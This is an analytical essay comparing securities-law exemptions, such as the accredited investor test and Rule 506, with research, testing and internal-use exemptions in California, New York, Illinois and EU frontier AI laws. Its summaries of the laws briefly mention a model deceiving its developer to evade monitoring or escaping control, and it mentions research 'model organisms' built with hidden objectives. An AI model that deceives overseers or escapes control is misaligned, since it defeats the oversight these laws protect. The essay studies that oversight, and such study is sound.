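# Exemptions for Open-Weight Models, Research and Internal Use in AI Law: Lessons from Securities Regulation

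## What an exemption does in securities law and in AI law

An exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that releases a person, thing or activity from duties that would otherwise apply. United States securities law has relied on exemptions since the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company that wants to sell shares or bonds to register the sale first by filing a detailed account of its business and finances with the government and making it public. A company that sells only to a limited group of buyers can often skip registration. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have a similar structure. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own documentation and risk management duties. Each law leaves some activities, such as outside testing or work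 below a certain size, with fewer duties or none.

Securities lawyers have had more than ninety years to find weak points in the exemptions in securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers the 1933 Act, has had nearly as long to repair them. The oldest AI exemption has applied for less than two years. This difference in experience is the main reason to compare the two sets of exemptions.

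Hardly anyone seems to have published a comparison of exemptions in securities law and AI law. The law firm Akerman came close in an alert on Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315, written shortly before the governor signed it. It called the bill's approach "loosely analogous to federal securities laws" because the bill gives Illinois no power to decide which models are good or bad. Developers have to make disclosures, and the public has to judge for itself on a "buyer beware" basis.

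Someone who buys an unregistered share has agreed to take a risk and can usually lose no more than the purchase price. Securities exemptions rely heavily on that agreement, but in AI the person at risk is often not a buyer. If someone uses a frontier model to make a pathogen, the victims may never have used the model or heard of its developer, and they could not have protected themselves by reading the developer's disclosures and avoiding the model. New York's law, in the text from the New York State Senate (2026), does not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to property, and Illinois has a matching clause, so both laws leave out the loss that securities law is most concerned with.

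The lack of consent from those harmed almost defeats the argument that AI law can exempt sophisticated users because securities law exempts sales to sophisticated investors. A skilled laboratory can accept a risk for itself but not for its neighbours. The comparison is more useful for deciding how to structure exemptions. Any law with exemptions has to settle whether a thing stays exempt once the first recipient passes it on, and whether a company may divide a regulated act into unregulated parts. Neither problem depends on the victim's consent. Even in securities law, the person harmed may have bought from the first buyer and been ineligible for the original exempt sale. If anything, the absence of consent is a reason to make AI exemptions narrower than securities exemptions, though narrow exemptions also mean losing some research and testing. These are inferences from how the rules work,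 and no court or agency has endorsed them.

### Registration and the ways around it

Section 5 of the 1933 Act makes it unlawful to offer a security before filing a registration statement, or to sell it before that statement takes effect, unless an exemption applies. The rule covers every offer and sale, so even a retired teacher who sells ten shares through a broker needs an exemption. Section 4(a)(1) provides one for sales by anyone other than the issuer (the company whose security it is), an underwriter or a dealer.

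The core of a registration statement is the prospectus, which contains audited accounts and describes the company's business, management, risks and plans for the money it raises. SEC staff may review it for gaps and misleading statements, but they do not rule on whether the investment is a good one. Akerman saw the same feature in SB 315.

Congress exempted some sales from registration for two reasons. First, registration is slow and expensive, and legal and auditing fees could consume much of the money a small company raises. Second, some buyers do not need the protection. An insurance company that negotiates a loan directly with the borrower can ask for its financial records and has staff who can understand them, so a public filing would add little. An exemption removes the duty to register, but the federal rules against fraud still apply to exempt sales.

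The main routes around registration are these:

- Section 4(a)(2) exempts a sale by the issuer that involves no public offering, which is the original form of the private placement, though the statute does not define "public offering".
- Regulation D, which the SEC adopted in 1982, sets out conditions for exempt offerings, and its most important rule, Rule 506, lets a company raise any amount of money, mainly from accredited investors (buyers who qualify by income, wealth or professional status).
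- Regulation S, from 1990, places offers and sales outside the United States beyond the reach of section 5 if they meet its conditions.
- Rule 144, from 1972, sets the conditions, chiefly a waiting period, on which holders of restricted securities (those bought in an exempt sale) may resell them to the public.

Securities law has other exemptions, including those for crowdfunding and for offerings within a single state, but most of the history that matters for AI concerns these four.

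The SEC is still revising the rules for both registered and exempt offerings. In May 2026 it proposed to make registration easier by letting more companies use Form S-3, a short form. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, describe this as potentially the most significant offering reform in over twenty years. In September the SEC proposed to let more people buy unregistered securities by opening private markets to those who pass an exam (Shaw 2026, *SEC rule would let investors take exam to qualify as accredited*).

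### The three state laws and the EU AI Act

The three American laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the "same core regulatory template", and whole paragraphs match word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally rather different. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes, and on March 27, 2026 signed a rewritten version that follows California's law. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, takes effect the same day, although Latham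 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of its main duties don't begin until January 1, 2028.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers, and only they have the heavier duties.

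The first of those duties requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it secures the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models, and how it handles risks from its own internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. In Illinois, the framework duty begins in 2028.

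Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

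Every frontier developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

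These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

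New York and Illinois add a requirement that resembles registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but contains nothing about any model, so it is much closer to an entry in a business register than to a prospectus.

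The EU AI Act is broader. Since August 2, 2025, it has imposed duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the developer, when it places the model on the EU market, meaning it first supplies the model there. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models.

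Here is where the four laws release the activities in question:

| Activity | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing open weights | No exemption; giving third parties a model to use, modify or copy is deployment | No technical documentation or information for companies building on the model, unless it has systemic risk |
| Research | New York only: colleges and universities in the state, for academic research, and the Empire AI research consortium | Models developed and used solely for scientific research and development |
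| Testing | Giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment; Illinois adds "researching" | Research, testing and development before market release, except tests in real-world conditions |
| Internal use | Not deployment, so no transparency report; large developers still cover it in the framework and in regular summaries to the state | Model duties begin at market release; a recital releases some purely internal use, but not for systemic-risk models |
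| Small developers | No duties below 10^26 operations; no framework or risk summaries at or below $500 million in revenue | No revenue line; systemic-risk duties presumed only above 10^25 operations |

### Exemptions by person, by transaction and by size

These exemptions work in different ways and invite different kinds of abuse. Some depend on who a person is. In securities law that person is usually the buyer, as with the accredited investor. In the state AI laws, the clearest example depends on the developer instead. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the law. An exemption of this kind is only as reliable as its test for who qualifies, and people have a reason to interpret the test too broadly or to use the name of someone who passes it.

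Other exemptions depend on the activity. Section 4(a)(2) covers a sale without a public offering, and the testing exemption in the state laws covers the transfer of a model for a particular purpose. Companies may be tempted to relabel what they do to qualify, for example by describing a commercial release as an evaluation. Exemptions by size set a numerical limit, such as Rule 504 of Regulation D, which covers offerings of up to $10 million in twelve months. A number is easier to check than a purpose, but companies can plan to stay just under it, and it can go out of date.

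An exemption can also combine these types. New York exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research, so the exemption depends on both the institution and the activity.

The reasons for the AI exemptions match the securities reasons only in part. Cost is one reason for the AI exemptions. According to the findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But California also relies on a judgement that smaller or less advanced models are, for now, less dangerous, whereas securities law relies on buyers who can look after themselves. The same findings state that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. California's judgement can therefore become outdated much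 faster than a judgement that an investor is rich, since a rich investor will probably still be rich next year.

### Exemptions inside definitions

New York's university clause is in a section headed "Exceptions", but none of the three states' laws has a clause that exempts internal use. That exemption follows from the definition of "deploy", which in all three laws means making a frontier model available to a third party. A company that runs a new model only on its own projects has not deployed it, so it owes no transparency report.

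Small differences in wording can change what counts as deploying a model. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as making it available, except as reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models. Under that definition, a company that used an unreleased model in its ordinary business would have deployed it. California and New York exclude transfers made primarily for "developing or evaluating" a model, while the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that Illinois enacted also excludes those made primarily for "researching" one, which may cover a good deal more.

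According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began the initial training of a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 concentrates on deployment instead. The later in a model's development a law applies, the more activity falls outside it without any express exemption.

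Other wording has a similar effect. New York and Illinois define a "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to leave out a government laboratory that trains its own frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's definition of a frontier developer as excluding companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models. The main civil penalties in the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but don't face these penalties. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

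Whether a law writes a limit into the duty or into a separate exemption can also affect who has to prove what. In securities cases, the party claiming an exemption has to prove that it applies. A state attorney general seeking to penalise a missing transparency report would presumably have to show first that the developer deployed the model, because deployment is part of the reporting duty. The developer holds most of the records of who received the model and for what purpose.

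## Who may buy: the accredited investor test

The 1933 Act does not define "public offering", so courts had to decide which sales are private. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953). Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and cereals, encouraged its staff to own its shares, and between 1947 and 1951 it sold them nearly $2 million of stock without registering any of it. Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co*, a case summary for law students, describes a policy of selling only to employees who asked how to buy, with supervisors usually mentioning the option only to "key employees".

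Ralston Purina argued that a chosen group of its key employees was not the public. But it used "key" loosely, for anyone in line for promotion or whom colleagues looked to for advice, and the employees who responded included an electrician, a stenographer and the foreman of a bakeshop. Two lower courts accepted the argument, but the Supreme Court rejected it. The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the people who receive the offer need the Act's protection. An offer to people who can "fend for themselves" is not a public one. Ralston Purina had not shown that its employees had access to the kind of information a registration statement would have given them, so it should have registered.

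The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an offer to executives might still be exempt, because their position gives them access to information about the company. Clark (1953), the justice who wrote the opinion, left the cost of registration out of it because cost had no bearing on the legal problem. In a letter to the Chief Justice a week before the decision, he estimated that registering the first offering would have cost less than $2,500, which he thought very little for such a company.

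### From a standard to a list

"Fend for themselves" is a sensible description of who can do without registration, but it is hard to use in advance. A company has to decide before selling whether buyers fit the description, and a court may review that decision later, often when the investment has failed and a buyer wants the money back. The company also had to consider everyone who received an offer, including people who never bought, and could lose the exemption for the whole offering because of one unsuitable person. It was also unclear how far expertise could make up for missing information until a federal appeals court held in 1977 that even an expert needs access to the facts.

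The SEC's first attempt at a safe harbor (a set of conditions that guarantees an exemption to anyone who meets them) was Rule 146 of 1974, which still left the company to judge each person's knowledge and experience. Regulation D replaced it in 1982 with something much easier to check. Rule 501 lists the categories of accredited investor, and a company that sells only to people in those categories does not have to assess anyone's financial judgement. As Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, set out the current rule, an individual can qualify with any of these:

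- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse, not counting the main home
- an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years and a reasonable expectation of the same this year
- a joint income with a spouse or partner above $300,000, on the same terms
- certain professional licences or credentials.

An investor's home counted towards the $1 million net worth threshold until 2010, when Congress excluded it in the Dodd-Frank Act. Before then, a couple who had bought a house in an expensive city decades earlier could qualify because of its value, even if they had no intention of selling it. The SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) added professional licences as a way to qualify, starting with three: the Series 7 for general securities sales, the Series 65 for investment advisers and the Series 82 for people who sell private placements. The SEC noted that candidates for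 the Series 7 and the Series 82 must already have a tie to a member firm of the industry's own regulator, which left the Series 65 as the practical option for an outsider.

According to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, the SEC has long described the definition as covering people whose financial sophistication and ability to bear a loss, or ability to fend for themselves, make registration unnecessary. Income and wealth are better evidence that a buyer can bear a loss than that the buyer is sophisticated, and they hardly show that the buyer has seen the company's accounts, the point on which Ralston Purina lost its case. Rule 506 does not require a company to give accredited investors any particular information, on the theory that people with money to invest can insist on seeing its accounts. When SEC staff reviewed the definition in 2023, they had no good data on how often accredited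 investors get the information they need, or on whether richer ones have more power to demand it.

An AI law that exempts people based on who they are faces a similar trade-off. A credential such as university status is easy to check, while testing directly whether a laboratory can keep a dangerous model secure would be more relevant but much less predictable.

### Ticking a box or proving it

Rule 506 has two branches, which differ mainly in how the company may find investors and how much proof of status it needs.

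Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise the offering. It typically approaches people it or its broker already knows and sends them a questionnaire listing the accredited categories. The investor ticks one and returns the signed form. The company needs only a reasonable belief that the answer is true, so it can keep the exemption even if the investor lied convincingly. It doesn't normally have to ask for a tax return, but it can't ignore obvious signs that the answer is wrong.

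The company may also sell to up to 35 people who are not accredited, if each has enough financial experience to judge the investment, alone or with an adviser. It must then give those buyers much fuller disclosure, and companies rarely sell to them. Cooley PubCo reports the SEC staff's estimate that about 9.6 million investors took part in Regulation D offerings that began between 2009 and 2022, and that about 27,900 of them, or 0.3%, were not accredited. The rule still allows the individual judgement behind the Ralston Purina decision, but in practice companies almost always rely on the list of accredited categories instead.

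Congress ordered the second branch, Rule 506(c), in 2012, and it has applied since 2013. A company that uses it may advertise to anyone, but every buyer must be accredited, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this beyond having the buyer tick a box. To verify income, the company can review tax forms for the past two years and obtain a written statement that the investor expects to earn as much this year. To verify wealth, it can review recent bank or brokerage statements together with a credit report. It can also accept a letter from the investor's broker, investment adviser, lawyer or accountant confirming that they recently verified the investor's status.

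Most private money is still raised under Rule 506(b), which requires less checking of investors than Rule 506(c). SEC figures reproduced by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) show that companies and funds raised $378 billion under Rule 506(b) in the year to June 2025 and $24 billion, about 6% of the combined total, under Rule 506(c). Many investors presumably don't want to send their tax returns to a company they found through an advertisement.

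In March 2025 SEC staff made verification much easier. Cahill's *SEC Staff Issues No Action Letter Addressing Accredited Investor Status Verification* (2025) reports that Latham & Watkins wrote to the staff on March 6 about using a high minimum investment as evidence of status, and the staff replied on March 12. The law firm Dechert lists the conditions. The buyer must agree to invest at least $200,000, or $1 million for a legal entity, and must state in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the investment. The company must not actually know that either statement is false.

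Few people can put $200,000 of their own money into one private investment without being accredited, so the method is probably right most of the time. But someone with a modest salary and $700,000 in savings, who is not accredited, could invest that much and have more than a quarter of those savings in a single company. The only remaining safeguard would be a signed statement, which is close to the self-certification that Rule 506(c) was supposed to improve on. The method also treats a large investment as evidence that the investor can afford it, so the people who invest the most get the lightest check.

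Dechert expects the letter to simplify Rule 506(c) considerably. Most of the fundraising in Mayer Brown's figures predates the letter, so the balance between the two branches may already have shifted. The staff have since become slightly stricter. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, describes a staff interpretation from early 2026 as an attempt to tighten verification, even as the SEC considers letting more people qualify.

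### How inflation widened the exemption

The limits of $200,000 and $1 million date from 1982, and the SEC has never adjusted them for inflation. ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023) reports what the SEC staff found when they did the sum. Consumer prices rose by a factor of about 3.038 between the adoption of the limits and 2022, so

$200,000 × 3.03784 = $607,568.

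Multiplying $1 million by the same factor gives $3,037,840. Dividing $200,000 by it shows that an income of that size in 2022 was worth about $65,800 in 1982 dollars. Inflation averaging only about 2.8% a year had cut the limit's value by two-thirds without anyone voting to lower it.

The test covered 1.51 million households (1.8% of the total) in 1983 and 24.3 million (18.5%) in 2022. Cooley PubCo reports the staff's estimate that limits adjusted for inflation would have covered 8.5 million households in 2022, or 6.51%. Inflation accounts for about 12 of the 16.7 percentage points of growth, and rising real incomes and wealth presumably account for much of the rest. The staff expect around 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the limits don't change.

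The SEC has had several chances to correct this. The Dodd-Frank Act requires it to review the definition every four years, and it did so in 2015, 2019 and 2023 (SEC, 2023). In the rulemaking that led to the 2020 amendments, the SEC asked whether to make a one-time adjustment, received mixed comments and made no adjustment. The 2023 report contained no recommendations. In 2022, the SEC's Small Business Advisory Committee had recommended keeping the current limits and considering indexation only from then on, which would have preserved the growth in eligibility that inflation had already caused.

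That outcome is easy to understand politically, because full adjustment in 2022 would have taken accredited status away from nearly 16 million households. The companies and funds that sell to them would have lost many potential investors. The longer a limit goes unadjusted, the more people have a reason to oppose adjusting it. A duty to review the limit does little about this, because the reviewer can leave it unchanged.

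Securities law also contains a limit that adjusts automatically. Investment advisers may charge fees based on investment gains only to "qualified clients", and one way to qualify is to have a net worth above a set figure. JD Supra's *SEC Announces 2026 Inflation Adjustment to Qualified Client Thresholds* explains that the SEC must adjust that figure every five years, to the nearest $100,000. In March 2026, when the SEC gave notice of the next increase, the figure was $2.2 million, excluding the client's home. Because the adjustments are regular and fairly small, none disqualifies very many people.

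This arrangement may change. *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status* (Almazora, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal that would make every accredited investor a qualified client and abolish the separate wealth test. A $1 million threshold, unchanged since 1982, would replace an indexed one of more than $2 million.

### How well wealth predicts sophistication

Carman and colleagues, most of them economists at the SEC, tested the proxy directly. In January 2024 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 6,392 people and found that 12.6% qualified as accredited investors. The staff report's figure was higher, at 18.5%, partly because it counted households rather than individuals. They then compared accredited investors with people who held investments but did not qualify.

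| Measure | Accredited investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mutual funds (out of 11) | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Financial literacy (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Numeracy (out of 3) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Use a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Have invested on a promise of high or guaranteed returns | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Own private securities | 4.3% | 1.1% |

Accredited investors know more on average, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. But the groups overlap heavily. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the survey's averages and spreads imply that a random accredited investor would outscore a random investor from the other group about 71% of the time on fund knowledge and only about 57% of the time on numeracy, where 50% would mean no difference.

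Accredited investors' scores were also low in absolute terms. They averaged 5.9 out of 11 on the fund questions, which asked them to mark statements as true or false. One statement was that it is possible to lose money in a stock mutual fund. Someone who guessed every answer would average 5.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the investors, because the survey also allowed "don't know" and scored it as wrong. Mutual funds are simpler and much better documented than most private placements, so this score gives little reason to think that the typical accredited investor could analyze a start-up's accounts.

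Many of the people the test wrongly lets in are probably retired or close to it. Net worth is by far the most common way to qualify, 45% of accredited investors were 60 or older, and about 13% had a household income below $50,000. Leaving retirement accounts out of net worth would cut the accredited share of the population from 12.6% to 9.4%. In the 2023 review, staff also worried that people with little investing experience had taken charge of large sums as employers moved from traditional pensions to individual accounts, and that those sums count towards the $1 million. These people may pass the test and still be unable to recover from a large loss.

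The figures on high or guaranteed returns are harder to interpret. The researchers asked about such returns to detect possible fraud, but some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary bank deposit, and wealthy people probably receive more sales pitches. The figures on professional help support the current test, since hiring an adviser is one way to fend for oneself. Only 4.3% of accredited investors reported owning private securities, so inflation has made far more people eligible to buy than have bought.

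It is harder to count the people the test wrongly keeps out, such as a finance lecturer on $90,000 a year, or an engineer who understands a start-up's product better than its investors do. The 2020 licences admitted some of them. In the survey, 1.7% of people said they held one of the three licences, and 61% of those qualified in no other way. The 1.7% must be too high, because it would mean more than 4 million licence holders, and the industry regulator counted about 628,000 registered representatives at the end of 2023. Carman and colleagues suggest that some respondents misunderstood the question, so the licences have probably let in far fewer people than the survey implies.

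### Testing knowledge instead

Supporters of broader access can accept most of this evidence. They argue that if wealth is a poor guide to sophistication, the SEC should test sophistication itself. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in September 2026 that financial limits are not the only sign of whether someone can judge an investment. On September 30 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on its planned exam, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator, would develop. It also asked about accrediting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners and holders of certain investment banking and research analyst licences. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours, cost about $100 and be open to anyone aged 18 or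 over. Those who pass would be accredited for ten years.

None of this had taken effect by the end of November. Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, reports that Vlad Tenev, head of the share-trading app Robinhood, was still arguing for a "forthcoming" change on November 30. O'Bannon (2026), in *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors*, notes that the accountants' professional body supports the plan for its members but questions whether it is a good one. Almazora also points to a bill that would let clients qualify through their financial advisers. Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* confirms that the core limits are still those of 1982.

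Alois calls the present rule "broken and discriminatory", and fairness is a large part of the case for change. An income of $200,000 is much rarer in rural Mississippi than in Manhattan, and commenters have told the SEC that the limits exclude some groups because of past discrimination. Fairness is also the main argument against raising the limits to match inflation. Carman and colleagues found that region and living in a city did not predict accredited status once they controlled for income, education and other characteristics. This doesn't answer the complaint, which is that a fixed limit excludes more people where incomes are lower.

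The exam would test knowledge better than a bank balance does, but it would not solve the other parts of the original problem. A 22-year-old with $5,000 in savings could pass and then lose all of it. The ten-year term is also generous, since someone who qualifies on income has to meet the limit again for each new purchase. Knowledge is also of limited use without information. Hunter notes that two days before the SEC asked about the exam, its staff published a statement on how funds value private assets such as rarely traded loans, whose prices depend heavily on assumptions and judgement. An investor who had passed the exam might know which questions to ask about those assumptions, but Rule 506 would not oblige the company to answer them.

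Supporters of the exam can reply that the law already lets the same 22-year-old put the whole $5,000 into one volatile public share. That is a fair point about losses, but a public company must at least publish its accounts. Regulation Crowdfunding, a separate exemption for small online offerings, lets almost anyone buy but caps how much non-accredited investors may invest in a year. The cap limits the losses of buyers who turn out to be unable to look after themselves.

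## Exemptions for universities and scientific research

Like the SEC's Rule 501, New York's AI law relies on accreditation, exempting accredited colleges and universities that develop models. The exemption has limited effect because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Hardly any university could pay for that alone. Prices may fall, though, and the state is paying for some academic computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists $90 million in capital grants for Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities, in a 2025 budget bill. For now, the exemption makes no difference to an ordinary academic laboratory, and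 it would matter only if a university trained a model on the scale of a large AI company's.

### New York's two versions

The legislature passed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June 2025. That version put its duties on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research.

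The same definition contained a transfer clause. If the owner of a frontier model transferred full intellectual property rights in it, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. A company that bought a model from a university on these terms would therefore have the duties even though it had not trained the model.

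Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The compromise that MultiState describes kept the university exemption but dropped the transfer clause, apparently along with the definition that contained it. The rewritten law uses California's definition, under which a frontier developer is whoever trained the model or started to train it.

The exemption also changed, and in the New York State Senate's 2026 text it covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State. The law, however, covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A university in Boston that ran its model on servers in Manhattan would have duties that Columbia would not. There is no obvious safety reason for this difference. The Empire AI consortium gets a broader exemption than the universities because its exemption has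 no "to the extent" condition. The consortium would still be exempt under this wording if it trained a model for a commercial partner.

California's law has no academic exemption, so a private university that trained a frontier model there would be a frontier developer like any other.

### "Sole purpose" in the EU Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" both of building them and of putting them into service. The article does not list any institutions, so a company can qualify, and a university does not qualify automatically.

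The EU AI Act's research exemption covers only systems that are both developed and used purely for science. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) applies this test to medical cases. A university is exempt if it builds a system to analyze cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory. A hospital research unit is not exempt if it moves its own lung cancer system into routine care. A university that buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research is not exempt either, because the company did not develop the system for science. (Otherwise a product's legal status would depend on which customer had bought it.) The hardest case is a system first developed to detect melanoma in patients, which its developers later turned into a pure research project. Read literally, the Act does not exempt it, which Meszaros and colleagues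 consider illogical.

The Act does not define scientific research. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which the Act doesn't define either. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis "under controlled conditions" with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research under REACH includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

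On that analogy, scientific research would include training small "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that researchers can study it. Finding better training methods for the next commercial model would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges problems with both halves of the test. Some pure science is enormous, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, where one collaboration's paper had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later.

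Another recital suggests a broader exemption, under which using a model for scientific research is enough, even if someone built the model for another purpose. Pistillo rejects that reading because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

### Who counts as a researcher

Legal scholars have criticized the EU exemption for protecting researchers too little and for being too easy to exploit. Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) covers Article 2(6) and the separate exemption in Article 2(8) for work done before a model's release. According to the University of Tübingen, where Finck holds the chair in law and AI, she finds both exemptions so ambiguous that researchers cannot tell when their work is exempt, and she calls for clearer guidance.

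Liane Colonna of Stockholm University had raised the opposite worry about the draft Act two years earlier. According to the summary in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argued that public and private bodies now often work together on research, and that either could use the exemption "as a shield" against its duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law "avoision", and its taxonomy of such tactics begins with the Act's scope.

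Finck and Colonna can both be right because the exemption's wording is vague. A cautious university lawyer will treat a doubtful project as covered by the law, while a bold company lawyer will treat it as exempt. The exemption would then fail the researchers it was written for and benefit some companies it was not meant to help. Meszaros and colleagues add that EU law has no common definition of scientific research, that original intentions are hard to prove, and that some funders require universities to take on a company as a partner. Even an honest researcher may not know whether a project will lead to a product.

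EU copyright law has a more detailed test for the organisation itself. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, explains that a research organisation can be a university, an institute or any other body whose main aim is scientific research, or education that includes it. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. This last condition is aimed at companies that set up institutes as fronts. Article 2(6) has no equivalent condition.

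The copyright test has its own gap, as a German case showed. LAION, a non-profit, had included a photograph by Robert Kneschke in a dataset for training AI, and Kneschke sued. The Hamburg Regional Court decided that LAION was doing non-commercial research. In the court's view, it did not matter that companies used the dataset to train commercial models, or that some of LAION's members did paid work for such companies. So even with close scrutiny of who controls the researcher, a test may place no limit on what others do with the results.

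Quintais thinks an organisation that passes the copyright test is also largely exempt from the AI Act when it mines text and data for research. This reading is more generous than the wording of Article 2(6), which bases the exemption on the model's purpose and doesn't mention organisations. But Quintais thinks the Act can apply if a university later makes a scientific model available commercially.

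Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes a much narrower safe harbor with four conditions:

- the institution is a non-profit
- its primary purpose is scientific research rather than product development
- everything it releases is for non-commercial use, under licences that apply the same terms to later versions
- only verified, legitimate researchers get access.

Atkinson was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models, until January 2025. Atkinson is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and breach of contract, but the conditions could also apply to an exemption from safety duties. The last two are the most useful addition to what New York and the EU have, because they continue to apply after the institution has released something. They are also the hardest to enforce, as Atkinson partly concedes, since the institution cannot get a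 copy back if a verified researcher leaks it.

### The case for a broad exemption

The main argument for a broad exemption is that a narrow one interferes with ordinary science. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act's duties could apply to many more researchers than the field realises. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the concern to publishing. Some legal scholars, whom Pistillo cites, argue that a public release usually ends the exemption, since it is unlikely to have science as its only purpose. If they are right, researchers could lose the exemption by publishing code and models so that others can check their results, which is both common and good scientific practice.

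In a related point about academic freedom, Kostov (2026) argues that a law that completely exempts scientific research can still give it too little protection if only the purest research counts as scientific. The EU's data protection law is more accommodating, since one of its recitals treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific.

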